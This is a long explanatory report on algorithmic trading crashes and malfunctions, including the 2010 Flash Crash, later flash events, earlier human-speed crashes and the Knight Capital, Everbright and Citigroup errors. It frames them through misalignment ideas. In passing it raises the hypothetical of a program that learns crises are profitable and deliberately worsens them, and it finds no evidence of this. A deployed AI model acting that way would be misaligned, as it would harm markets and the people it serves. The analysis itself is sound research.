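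The selling program counted all of that as volume. Suppose it sells 1,000 contracts and fast traders resell each one five times. That adds 6,000 contracts to the volume, so the program sells an extra 540 (9% of 6,000) in the next minute. With 11 resales instead of five, it sells an extra 1,080, which is more than the original 1,000, so the extra sales grow every minute. The rule relied on heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, but much of the trading was firms trying to get rid of contracts they had just bought.

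A safeguard called Stop Logic ended the fall in the E-mini. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the exchange's software suspends trading for five seconds when it detects a chain of stop-loss orders that would carry the price outside a preset range. For the E-mini, that range was six index points in either direction. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day. Five seconds is long enough for programs to post new bids, though too short for most people to make a decision.

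Share trading had no equivalent pause. The Dow's fall was too small to trigger the existing market-wide halt, as Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told a Senate committee two weeks later. While the E-mini recovered, many retail investors' stop-loss orders were still reaching markets with hardly any buyers. Some met only *stub quotes*, placeholder prices such as one cent that market makers post when they have to quote something but don't want to trade. Some buy orders likewise met very high stub quotes, and one Apple trade took place at almost $100,000 a share.

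Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges afterwards cancelled these trades, but not less extreme ones, such as sales at a 40% loss. Regulators later introduced automatic halts for individual shares.

### Whether fast traders changed their behaviour

The CFTC gave Kirilenko and colleagues records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each of the more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much, and classified them by their behavior on the three days before the crash. They labelled the 16 most active accounts high-frequency traders and about 190 others market makers. The high-frequency traders' share of trading volume fell from 34% on the earlier days to 29% on 6 May, and the market makers' share fell from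 10% to 9%.

The high-frequency traders and the market makers both bought as the price fell, but neither group could have absorbed the sale. The high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. These limits were much the same as on the previous days. Investors reducing their holdings sold almost 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

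To find out whether the groups changed their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated how each group's inventory responded to the price, second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + error.

Here yₜ is the group's inventory in second t, Δyₜ is the change in inventory, and Δpₜ is the change in price. β₀ is positive if the group buys while the price is rising and sells while it is falling, and negative if the group trades against price movements, as a traditional market maker does. The researchers then let all these coefficients differ during the crash and tested whether they did.

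The high-frequency group's response to prices barely changed while prices were falling, with only one price coefficient significantly different. The market makers' response did change, and they seem to have reacted to price movements with a longer delay than usual.

The high-frequency group's usual β₀ was positive, so its result is less reassuring than it may sound. On ordinary days, these accounts made 34% of the sales that hit the best bid, but 55% of the last hundred contracts sold before that bid was exhausted. This is what one would expect of firms that pick off outdated quotes, as the snipers in London do. A firm that keeps its inventory small and sells just ahead of price drops will sell into a crash if it trades as usual. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency group quickly sold about 2,000 contracts it had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further. The market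 makers held the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

In a 2011 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The published abstract reports only that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change. The two statements are compatible, since unchanged behaviour can do more damage in a thin market than in a deep one. The data contain completed trades but no cancelled orders, so they can't show who withdrew the bids that had filled the book that morning.

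### Was one sale enough?

Several traders and market specialists rejected the official explanation when it appeared, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. One reason to doubt it is that the 75,000 contracts were less than 2% of the day's trading. About 2.4 million E-minis had changed hands on each of the previous three days, and more than twice as many did on 6 May.

That comparison understates the sale, because more than a third of the day's volume came from high-frequency traders and market makers, which bought and sold all day but never held much. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, almost exactly the amount by which long-term investors' sales exceeded their purchases over the same minutes. If everyone else had acted the same way without the program, those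 sales and purchases would have roughly balanced.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the official account. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the regulators' preliminary findings describe a firm that did nothing but sell between 2:32 and 2:51. If this was the same sale, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes after the pause, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. A sale of that size was evidently not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present. An explanation also has to cover why the buyers disappeared before 2:45 and returned afterward.

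Heavy message traffic doesn't explain the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond and compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages. Markets were under similar stress on 9 August, and prices followed a similar path over the same hour, but without the sudden plunge.

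### Broken links between markets

A seller of E-minis normally reaches buyers in other markets, because arbitrage programs buy the contract and sell SPY, a fund that trades on the stock exchanges and tracks the same index. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that this link broke and left the seller dependent on buyers in a single market. They call their evidence "suggestive". Part of the evidence is that the shares whose prices were first to diverge between exchanges were also the first to crash, as Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

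The broken link between the E-mini and SPY could have made the last minute of the fall much worse, but it didn't start the fall. Aldrich and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen date the break to about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling abruptly for more than two minutes.

The cables and computers seem to have been working, since orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to E-mini prices within 7 or 8 milliseconds until the pause. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the arbitrage firms had reached their risk limits. In a normal market, prices go up and down, so these firms can soon undo their trades. On 6 May the price moved only one way, and they would have accumulated more and more E-minis while owing more and more SPY shares. Eventually, they would have had to turn down even trades that looked certain to profit. Long-Term Capital Management had been in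 a similar position in 1998, though over weeks rather than minutes.

The pause did not restore the normal relationship between the markets. Nasdaq orders stopped responding to the E-mini altogether after 2:45:33, and the relationship returned to normal only at about 2:55. Aldrich and colleagues therefore doubt that the pause was entirely beneficial, and they found another possible reason for the recovery. As the crash began, public reports of SPY trades arrived later and later, so traders were seeing old prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. A firm that can't tell which prices are current has a good reason to stop trading. But rapid trading could also have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

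### Order flow that market makers feared

In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) call order flow *toxic* when it comes from people who know more than the market makers they trade with. They argue that order flow became increasingly toxic in the hours and days before the crash and that market makers eventually left the market to protect themselves.

Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into buckets of equal volume and calculates for each bucket

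|volume from buyers − volume from sellers| / total volume,

where "volume from buyers" means trades that a buyer initiated. VPIN is the average over recent buckets. If sellers initiated 7,000 of the 10,000 contracts in a bucket and buyers 3,000, the result is 0.4. A high value means that orders are coming mostly from one side, which may be because somebody knows something. O'Hara said that the measure reached historic levels at least an hour before the crash, according to innovations-report's *Stock Market 'Flash' Crashes Now Can be Predicted, Thanks to Cornell Metric*. If so, regulators could have used it as an alarm.

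In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and predicted volatility poorly. Easley and colleagues disputed this in a 2014 rejoinder, writing that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and an analysis they had never performed.

Part of the disagreement is about how to tell buying from selling. Easley and colleagues infer this from price changes over short intervals, so when the price drops sharply, they count most of the volume in that interval as selling. VPIN therefore rises whenever prices move sharply, whoever is trading. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), Andersen and Bondarenko report that in their tests VPIN added nothing to what current volume and volatility already show. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (2015), they checked the inferred buying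 and selling against detailed records of quotes and trades. The method did worse than a simple standard rule, and VPIN's apparent ability to predict volatility came entirely from the method's errors.

These criticisms cast doubt on VPIN as a warning signal, but they don't show that market makers stayed in the market. Buy orders in the E-mini shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. Fear of better-informed sellers, full inventories and unreliable data are all plausible reasons. A market maker that sees mostly sell orders can't tell whether the seller knows bad news or has set up a program badly, and it protects itself the same way in both cases.

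### Navinder Sarao's orders

In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that doesn't settle whether his orders caused the crash.

According to the criminal complaint, his program most often placed 600 contracts for sale at each of four price levels, from the fourth-best to the seventh-best. These 2,400 contracts were too far from the current price to trade immediately, but they made the supply look larger. Hendershott, who co-wrote the study of New York's automatic quotes, analysed the order book for the CFTC and concluded that such imbalances between buy and sell orders affect prices.

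Aldrich and colleagues tested this on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. They estimated

rₜ = β₀ + β₁dₜ₋₁ + error,

where r is the price change over five seconds and d is the number of contracts for sale minus the number of bids at the chosen levels, five seconds earlier. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at Sarao's levels went with a price fall of 0.0135 basis points. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. Without 6 May in the sample, even the tiny effect was no longer statistically significant.

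In the feedback formula, a gain of 0.99 multiplies a shock by 100, which would turn 0.0135 basis points into about 1.4. The direct price effect of such a set of orders could have caused the crash only if the gain was practically 1 or higher, and in that case almost any sale that afternoon could have done the same.

Sarao's orders could also have raised the gain itself. The book was unusually lopsided in the half hour before the crash, mostly at the deeper levels he used. If other firms' programs treated this as a warning and cancelled their bids, each later sale would have moved the price further. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, because nobody outside those firms knows which signals their programs used. An average over 34 days, nearly all of them calm by comparison, is also weak evidence about a market close to collapse. They still consider it highly unlikely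 that Sarao caused the crash, and find that the large sale and the unsettled market explain it well enough.

### A badly specified instruction

The explanations are more compatible than the disputes suggest. The sale pushed prices down, and the limits on market makers' and arbitrage firms' holdings explain why the market couldn't absorb it. Sarao's orders and the late data may have driven some buyers away, but the evidence for their role is much weaker than the evidence for the sale and the limits. How much further selling the falling price caused remains unknown, because trading records don't show which sales were reactions to it.

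The selling program is a clear case of what Hall calls misspecification, because it correctly followed an instruction that was wrong. Waddell & Reed wanted protection at a reasonable price, but the program's target contained only volume. Almgren and Chriss's objective at least penalises the cost of selling quickly. The program's rule had no such term, so a 5% drop in price did not make it sell more slowly. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the sale, by selling in a disconnected market. The program therefore acted against its owner's interests as well as the public's.

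The firms that stopped buying probably had programs that did what their owners wanted, which was to avoid holding a large inventory in a falling market. Market makers in the E-mini had no obligation to keep quoting prices. Each firm's caution made the market more dangerous for everyone else, as Danielsson and Uthemann expect of institutions that seek only to survive.

Nothing in the evidence suggests that any program learned to cause the crash or planned to profit from it. The selling program followed one fixed rule, and the high-frequency accounts traded much as they had all week. The crash therefore supports the predictions of runaway feedback and failure in unfamiliar conditions, but not Hall's worry about a program like Flo, which discovers that crises are profitable and deliberately worsens them.

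People can cause the same kind of fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva point to a 20% drop in US index futures at the opening of trading three days after the crash of October 1987, which regulators linked to large sell orders. But how a seller trades matters. According to the official report, Waddell & Reed had made a sale at least as large within the previous year by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

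## Other sudden crashes and the part algorithms played

The Flash Crash of 2010 drew attention because it hit a whole market, but sudden price moves without obvious news happen in individual shares every day. High-frequency firms usually dampen such a move when it affects one company, but tend to add to it when it affects several at once. Markets where people did most of the trading also crashed suddenly, sometimes much more deeply, though over hours or days.

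### One company or many

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) uses the same Nasdaq records of 26 high-frequency firms as Brogaard's earlier study of price accuracy. The accepted version, reproduced in Sokolov's *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), covers 40 large companies in 2008 and 2009. The researchers split each trading day into ten-second intervals, removed the part of each price change that the wider market explained, and kept the most extreme 0.1%. These 45,200 moves averaged 0.48%, about 17 times an ordinary ten-second change.

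For each move they calculated, in effect,

N = D − S,

where D is the net number of shares that high-frequency firms traded in the direction of the move with market orders, and S is the net number they supplied against it with standing orders. A negative N means that the firms cushioned the move. On average D was 2,296 and S was 2,539, so N was −243. The average hides a sharp difference:

| Companies moving at once | Number of extreme moves | N (shares per company) |
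|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | −1,296 |
| 2 | 7,326 | −55 (not statistically significant) |
| 3 | 4,353 | +389 |
| 10 | 690 | +796 |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | +1,684 |

The firms cushioned the largest quarter of moves by 546 shares on average, more than the smaller ones, so the size of a move did not drive them away. They did this whether or not the price later came back. The number of companies whose prices jumped at once did matter, because a firm that buys shares in ten falling companies can lose on all of them together. Sokolov estimates that the most the firms as a group might lose over the next ten seconds in a bad market was $936 when one company's price jumped, and more than $5,000 when over ten did. The firms then cut back all their trading, and their standing orders most of all. They also stopped cushioning, on average, after the fourth move in the same direction on one day.

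When several companies' share prices moved together, the trading firms bought or sold a net 549 shares per company in the direction of the move, only about 5% of the volume. They do not seem to start these moves either, since an extreme move was slightly less likely after they had been trading in the same direction as the price. But Nasdaq handled only 30–40% of trading in these shares, and the records don't cover what the same firms did elsewhere.

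A fast program can also trade many times in ten seconds. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 1.5-second moves in 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency firms made them significantly worse, while slower traders helped support prices. A firm that sold in the first second and bought during the next nine would produce both this result and the ten-second one. However, Sokolov's second-by-second breakdown of the average extreme move shows no such switch, so the disagreement is unresolved.

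### Crashes faster than people can react

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that very short crashes occur in an environment where only machines trade. Their 2012 draft, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, counts a crash or spike when a price ticks at least ten times in one direction and changes by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these in US shares between 2006 and 2011, roughly a dozen per trading day. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports a similar daily number several years later.

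Events shorter than about a second had a different pattern of sizes from longer ones. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to notice a checkmate, so Johnson and colleagues concluded that people played no part in the shorter events. They also thought that very fast programs must be simple and so have few strategies to choose from.

In their model, N traders watch the last m price changes and have 2^(m+1) distinct strategies available. If there are more strategies than traders, the typical price swing is about

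√N × √(1 − N / 2^(m+1)).

If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders share each one and act together, and the typical swing is at least about

N / √(3 × 2^(m+1)).

With m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, and raising the number of traders from 100 to 400 increases the swing from about 10 to 18. With m = 3 there are only 16, and the same change in the number of traders increases the swing from 14 to 58. Johnson calls such a group of programs a "cyber mob" in the University of Miami's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013).

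This is a mathematical version of Hall's worry about programs that become alike. But a model that reproduces a pattern may still have the wrong cause, and order records suggest a simpler one. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced 68% of them to *intermarket sweep orders*, which traders use to trade quickly on one exchange. US rules require the trader to take the best displayed prices on other exchanges as well, but not the next-best ones, so the order can keep trading at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better offers remain on another. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 0.4 seconds over 58 trades, 57 of which were marked as sweep orders.

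*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,529 events in the shares of large US companies during 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises, a single order moved the best quote by at least 0.5%. A person could have sent that order, so an event can be too fast for people to react to even if no programs reacted to one another. The result doesn't prove that people sent these orders, and the data record time only to the nearest second.

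Johnson and colleagues noticed that the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial companies, and compared the events to tiny cracks that appear before a fuselage breaks. It is at least as plausible that the financial crisis caused the events. Braun and colleagues point out that large orders are more likely in a crisis, and the events surged in September and October 2008, when banks were already in trouble.

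Whether sudden price moves have become more common depends on which moves are counted. Braun and colleagues cite research on US shares from 2001 to 2013 that found the monthly number of large one-minute moves fell slightly, while moves in many shares at once became more important. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites work by Lillo and co-authors that found growth in mini crashes. More moves in many shares at once would be a bad sign even if the total stayed the same, because those are the moves that high-frequency firms tend to worsen.

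The Tokyo Stock Exchange provides more direct evidence on the effects of speed. It introduced a much faster trading system, Arrowhead, in 2010. Sánchez Serrano reports that Jain and colleagues found that liquidity improved, but that orders in different shares became more correlated and flash crashes more frequent under stress. Because the study compares one exchange before and after the change, it can't rule out other causes.

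### Five episodes since 2014

| Date and market | Size of the move | Duration | Role of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2014, US government bonds | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points, then rebounded | 12 minutes | Fast firms offered smaller amounts, while bank dealers widened their spreads |
| 15 January 2015, Swiss franc | Euro fell from 1.20 francs to about 0.85 | About 20 minutes, with only part of the fall reversed | Banks' computers drove most of the move, while people supplied much of the liquidity |
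| 24 August 2015, US shares and funds | Dow fell about 6.6% at its lowest | Minutes after the opening | No single cause; automatic halts and market orders both played a part |
| 7 October 2016, sterling | About 9% against the dollar | A few minutes | Programs and people both withdrew |
| 10 October 2025, cryptocurrencies | Bitcoin fell about 14% from the day's high, many smaller coins far more | Steepest part within an hour | Exchanges' programs automatically closed borrowers' positions |

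**US government bonds.** On October 15, 2014, bond yields fell suddenly and rebounded, all within 12 minutes. Yields fall when prices rise, so the price of a ten-year bond jumped by roughly 1.4% and then dropped back. The US Treasury Department and four other agencies examined the episode in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, which they published in 2015. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, and the volume of standing orders had been shrinking since then. During the 12 minutes, bank dealers widened their spreads and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale. Specialist trading firms, most of them fast, kept their spreads narrow but cut the amounts on offer, which accounted for most of the fall in standing orders. They also sent most of the orders that pushed prices up and then down.

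The agencies found no single cause and no large order comparable to the 2010 sale. Funds that had borrowed to bet on higher interest rates had been closing those bets for weeks, but positions changed little during the 12 minutes.

**The Swiss franc.** The franc jumped because the Swiss National Bank, without warning, abandoned its promise to keep the euro above 1.20 francs at 9:30 GMT. The price had to change, so algorithms are relevant here only to how disorderly the change was. EBS, the main electronic platform for the franc, labels orders as coming from people, from banks' computers, or from the computers of trading firms and hedge funds. For a few seconds during 9:31, nobody was offering to buy euros for francs at any price. Over the first 20 minutes, banks' computers sent 61% of the orders that traded against standing offers, by volume, and accounted for more than three-quarters of the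 franc's rise. People sent only 19% of those orders but posted half of the standing offers that traded.

| Euro–franc trading on EBS | 5–14 January | 15 January |
|---|---|---|
| People's share of liquidity supplied | 39% | 68% |
| Bank computers' share of liquidity supplied | 54% | 25% |
| Bank computers' share of price variance | 45% | 91% |

People also charged less for supplying liquidity than the computers of trading firms and hedge funds did. People's median effective spread rose from 0.21 to 0.92 basis points, while the computers' rose from 0.21 to 1.91.

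These figures don't show that banks' own strategies caused the disorder. About 30% of banks' computer trading passes on customers' orders, including the forced closing of losing positions. The central bank may also have been among the human buyers. Removing trades that resembled its past interventions lowers people's share of liquidity on the day from 68% to 64%, so central bank buying probably doesn't explain the result.

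**US shares and funds.** Prices opened sharply lower after falls around the world, and the single-share trading halts that regulators had introduced after 2010 were severely tested for the first time. According to Financial Advisor's report on an SEC analysis, exchanges halted trading more than 1,000 times in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares. The SEC also said market orders added to the selling. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, as the SEC's chair said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015).

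Arbitrage programs can't safely close such a gap if some of those shares have not opened or have stopped trading, because nobody knows what the fund is worth. Halting trading in one share to give buyers time can therefore remove buyers from another market.

**Sterling.** Sterling fell suddenly in early Asian trading, when few sterling dealers were at work. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found several contributing factors and no single driver. Stop-loss orders added to the selling, as did firms hedging options. A firm that has sold an option that pays out when sterling falls can hedge by selling sterling, but has to sell more as the price drops. In the speech *Market Functioning* (2017), Salmon, the Bank of England's head of markets, said that both human and automated traders withdrew liquidity.

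**Cryptocurrencies.** Prices were already falling when President Trump announced new tariffs on China. Many traders had borrowed heavily. If a trader puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin, a 10% fall wipes out the deposit, so the exchange's program sells the position shortly before that. Each sale lowers the price, which can trigger more sales. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions, held by over 1.6 million traders, that were closed this way within a day. Some exchanges ran short of money to cover the losses and forcibly closed profitable positions too, which exposed traders who had thought they were hedged.

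The liquidation programs protected the exchange from unpaid debts, as their owners had intended. Like the selling program of 2010, they were not designed to wait for a better price.

### Crashes at human speed

On Monday 28 May 1962, the Dow fell 5.7%. People handled every order. The ticker tape that reported trades finished more than two hours late, so investors were selling without knowing current prices. By Thursday the index had recovered the whole loss, though it fell again in June. The SEC's *Special Study of Securities Markets* (1963) could not isolate a cause. It described a complicated interaction of motives and mechanisms that can suddenly start a downward spiral.

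In October 1987, a written rule played a larger part. *Portfolio insurance* was meant to stop a fund's value from falling below a chosen floor by selling as prices fell. A simple version holds shares worth

m × (W − F),

where W is the fund's value, F the floor and m a fixed multiple. Take a $100 million fund with a floor of $80 million and a multiple of 3. It holds $60 million in shares. If shares fall 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and the rule allows only $42 million in shares. It now has $54 million, so it must sell $12 million, whatever the reason for the fall. Sales of this kind are what the feedback gain measures.

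On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%. Computers calculated how much portfolio insurers should sell, but people carried out much of the selling, partly by shouting orders in Chicago's futures pits. The presidential task force that investigated the crash reported in 1988 that portfolio insurers' sales made up about $4 billion of nearly $20 billion in index futures, and just under $2 billion of nearly $21 billion in New York shares. Other institutions sold because they expected the insurers to sell. Portfolio insurance can't be the whole explanation, because it was rare outside the United States, and Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month.

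The losses of August 2007 are the closest precedent for a crash among similar programs. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that many quantitative funds resembled. Each day it sets the holding in share i in proportion to

−(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N,

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ the average return of all N shares. It therefore buys yesterday's losers and bets against yesterday's winners. The average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money pursued the same opportunities, and funds had to borrow more to keep up their profits.

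From 7 to 9 August the strategy lost 6.9%. A fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of bets on falling prices for each $1 of its own money would have lost about 27%. On 10 August the strategy regained 5.9%, or nearly 24% for such a fund, but a fund that had closed its positions on the 9th missed the recovery. The S&P 500 index rose on 7 and 8 August, so most investors saw nothing unusual.

Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, and so moved prices against everyone with similar holdings. They inferred this from prices and did not see the funds' accounts. In a 2011 follow-up using records of individual trades, they also found that market makers temporarily withdrew money, starting on 8 August 2007.

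### What recurs and what needs speed

In 1987, 2007 and 2025, many traders had positions or rules that made them sell at the same time. Borrowing turned losses into forced sales in 2007 and 2025, and did the same to many small currency traders in 2015. Market makers pulled back in nearly every case. In 1987 some dealers stopped answering their telephones, which had much the same effect as a program cancelling its quotes.

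None of this requires fast computers, but speed makes the sub-second events possible and lets nearly all the standing offers in a market disappear before anyone can find out why. Automation also adds a dependence on data, because a program may treat as real an absurd price that a person might recognise as a mistake. During the 2025 crash, the exchange Binance valued some customers' collateral at prices from its own nearly empty order books, including about 65 cents for a token meant to be worth a dollar. Programs then closed positions because of those prices, and Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

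Algorithms have not produced a deeper one-day crash in US shares than the one in 1987. This doesn't show that they made markets safer, because exchanges introduced market-wide halts after 1987 and added halts for individual shares after 2010. Five episodes are also too few to measure a change in how often crashes happen. The BIS says that flash events now occur in a broader range of markets than before. This fits the spread of electronic trading, but thinner markets or better records could also explain it.

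### Who lost, and how far the damage spread

Prices usually recovered quickly. The ten-year Treasury yield ended the day 0.06 percentage points below where it had opened. Sterling fell from $1.26 to $1.15 and then recovered to $1.24, according to The Independent. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the very short crashes had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move dozens of trades later.

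A quick recovery doesn't help people whose orders trade at the bottom. On 24 August 2015, those people were investors who had sold funds with market orders or stop-losses. In January 2015, small currency traders lost more than they had deposited. The British broker Alpari became insolvent, and its American rival FXCM needed a $300 million loan. Traders in the sterling crash suffered no significant losses, according to the BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says*. Bitcoin, by contrast, ended 2025 well below its price before that October's crash.

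Under the definitions Sánchez Serrano uses, an event is systemic only if it threatens important institutions or the financial system's ability to provide credit, so large investor losses alone are not enough. None of the five episodes brought down a bank or required a government rescue. Even the franc's jump mostly disrupted trading in the franc itself. Spreads between the euro, dollar and yen widened that day but soon narrowed, and computers kept supplying liquidity in those currencies.

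The slower crashes lasted longer, but did not cause a wider collapse either. The Dow took until 1989 to regain its level from before the 1987 crash, yet the US economy kept growing until 1990, helped by the Federal Reserve's promise to supply banks with money. The quantitative funds' losses came at the start of a financial crisis, but if Khandani and Lo are right, trouble in mortgages spread to the funds, not the other way round.

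## Malfunctions, and whether the algorithms could be stopped

In the crashes described so far, most programs did roughly what their owners had asked. Trading firms have also lost large sums through programs that did things their owners did not want, which is good evidence of misalignment in this simple sense. There is no comparable evidence that trading algorithms resist correction. When firms were slow to stop a faulty program, it was because their staff did not understand the fault or had no quick way to switch the program off.

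### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure back nine years.

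1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, which from then on would not stop if anything activated it.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
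4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work.
5. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
6. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

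If a customer wanted 500 shares, the eighth server bought 500 and kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded the order as complete, but that information never reached the router. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

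### Why the fix made it worse

While the router was still trading, Knight's technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a natural response when a system fails after an update. Here the previous version was the dangerous one:

| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| New | Handled normally | Handled correctly as a retail order |
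| Old | Handled normally | Activates Power Peg, which does not stop |

The old code had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag. On 1 August orders did carry it, so after the change the other seven servers began doing the same thing as the eighth.

Knight had no written plan for such an incident, and its technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

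Several controls could have limited the loss. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. A cap on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, so the firm already had the technology.

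In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones, so much of Knight's loss was a gain for whoever took the other side.

### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

Everbright, a Chinese brokerage, ran an arbitrage program that traded funds against the shares they held. The firm had limited the program's traders to 80 million yuan for the day. At 11:05 a.m. the program produced 26,082 unintended orders within two seconds. An Everbright executive explained in Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) that one part of the system resent its orders if it got no reply from another part within 150 seconds.

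The orders came to 23.4 billion yuan, nearly 300 times the limit and well above the firm's net capital of 13.1 billion. Orders worth about 7.27 billion yuan traded. The Shanghai index rose 5.96% in about two minutes, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*. The index soon lost most of that gain, then rose again as rumours of good news spread.

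The part of the system that sent the orders did not check them against the money available, and the division's trades bypassed the firm's central risk controls. Caixin's sources said there was a commercial reason to leave out such checks, because orders then reached the exchange in less than half the time. The race for speed that Budish and colleagues describe therefore gives firms a reason to remove their own safeguards.

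The exchange's checks did not block the orders either, because each order was within the permitted price and size. The exchange checked that sellers owned their shares, but relied on brokers and banks to check that buyers had the money. Its monitoring staff identified Everbright's account at 11:06 and called the firm at 11:07.

Accounts differ on how the trading stopped. Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Chinese university case study of Everbright's internal controls, reproduces the firm's own report. According to that report, a trader noticed the abnormal amounts, cancelled the orders in bulk and shut the program down at 11:07. Caixin's source said that new orders kept appearing, that "there was no way to stop them", and that traders pulled out the network cable and the power cord. There is some reason to doubt the firm's version, because Zhang cites media reports that Everbright's programmers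 altered the system that night, before investigators could examine it.

The heaviest penalties were for what executives did after the error. Before telling the public about it, they arranged to sell index futures and funds to reduce the firm's losses. The Chinese regulator treated this as insider trading, took 523 million yuan in fines and confiscated profits, and banned four executives for life. The Irish Times' *IT glitch causes dark days at Everbright* gave an early estimate of €24 million for the trading loss, well under half the penalty.

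### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's error began when a trader in London, who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares, typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. One unit of the index cost about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked a field that should have shown the total. Its price feed was down, however, and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, shows what happened to the orders:

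| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits that traders could not override | $248 billion |
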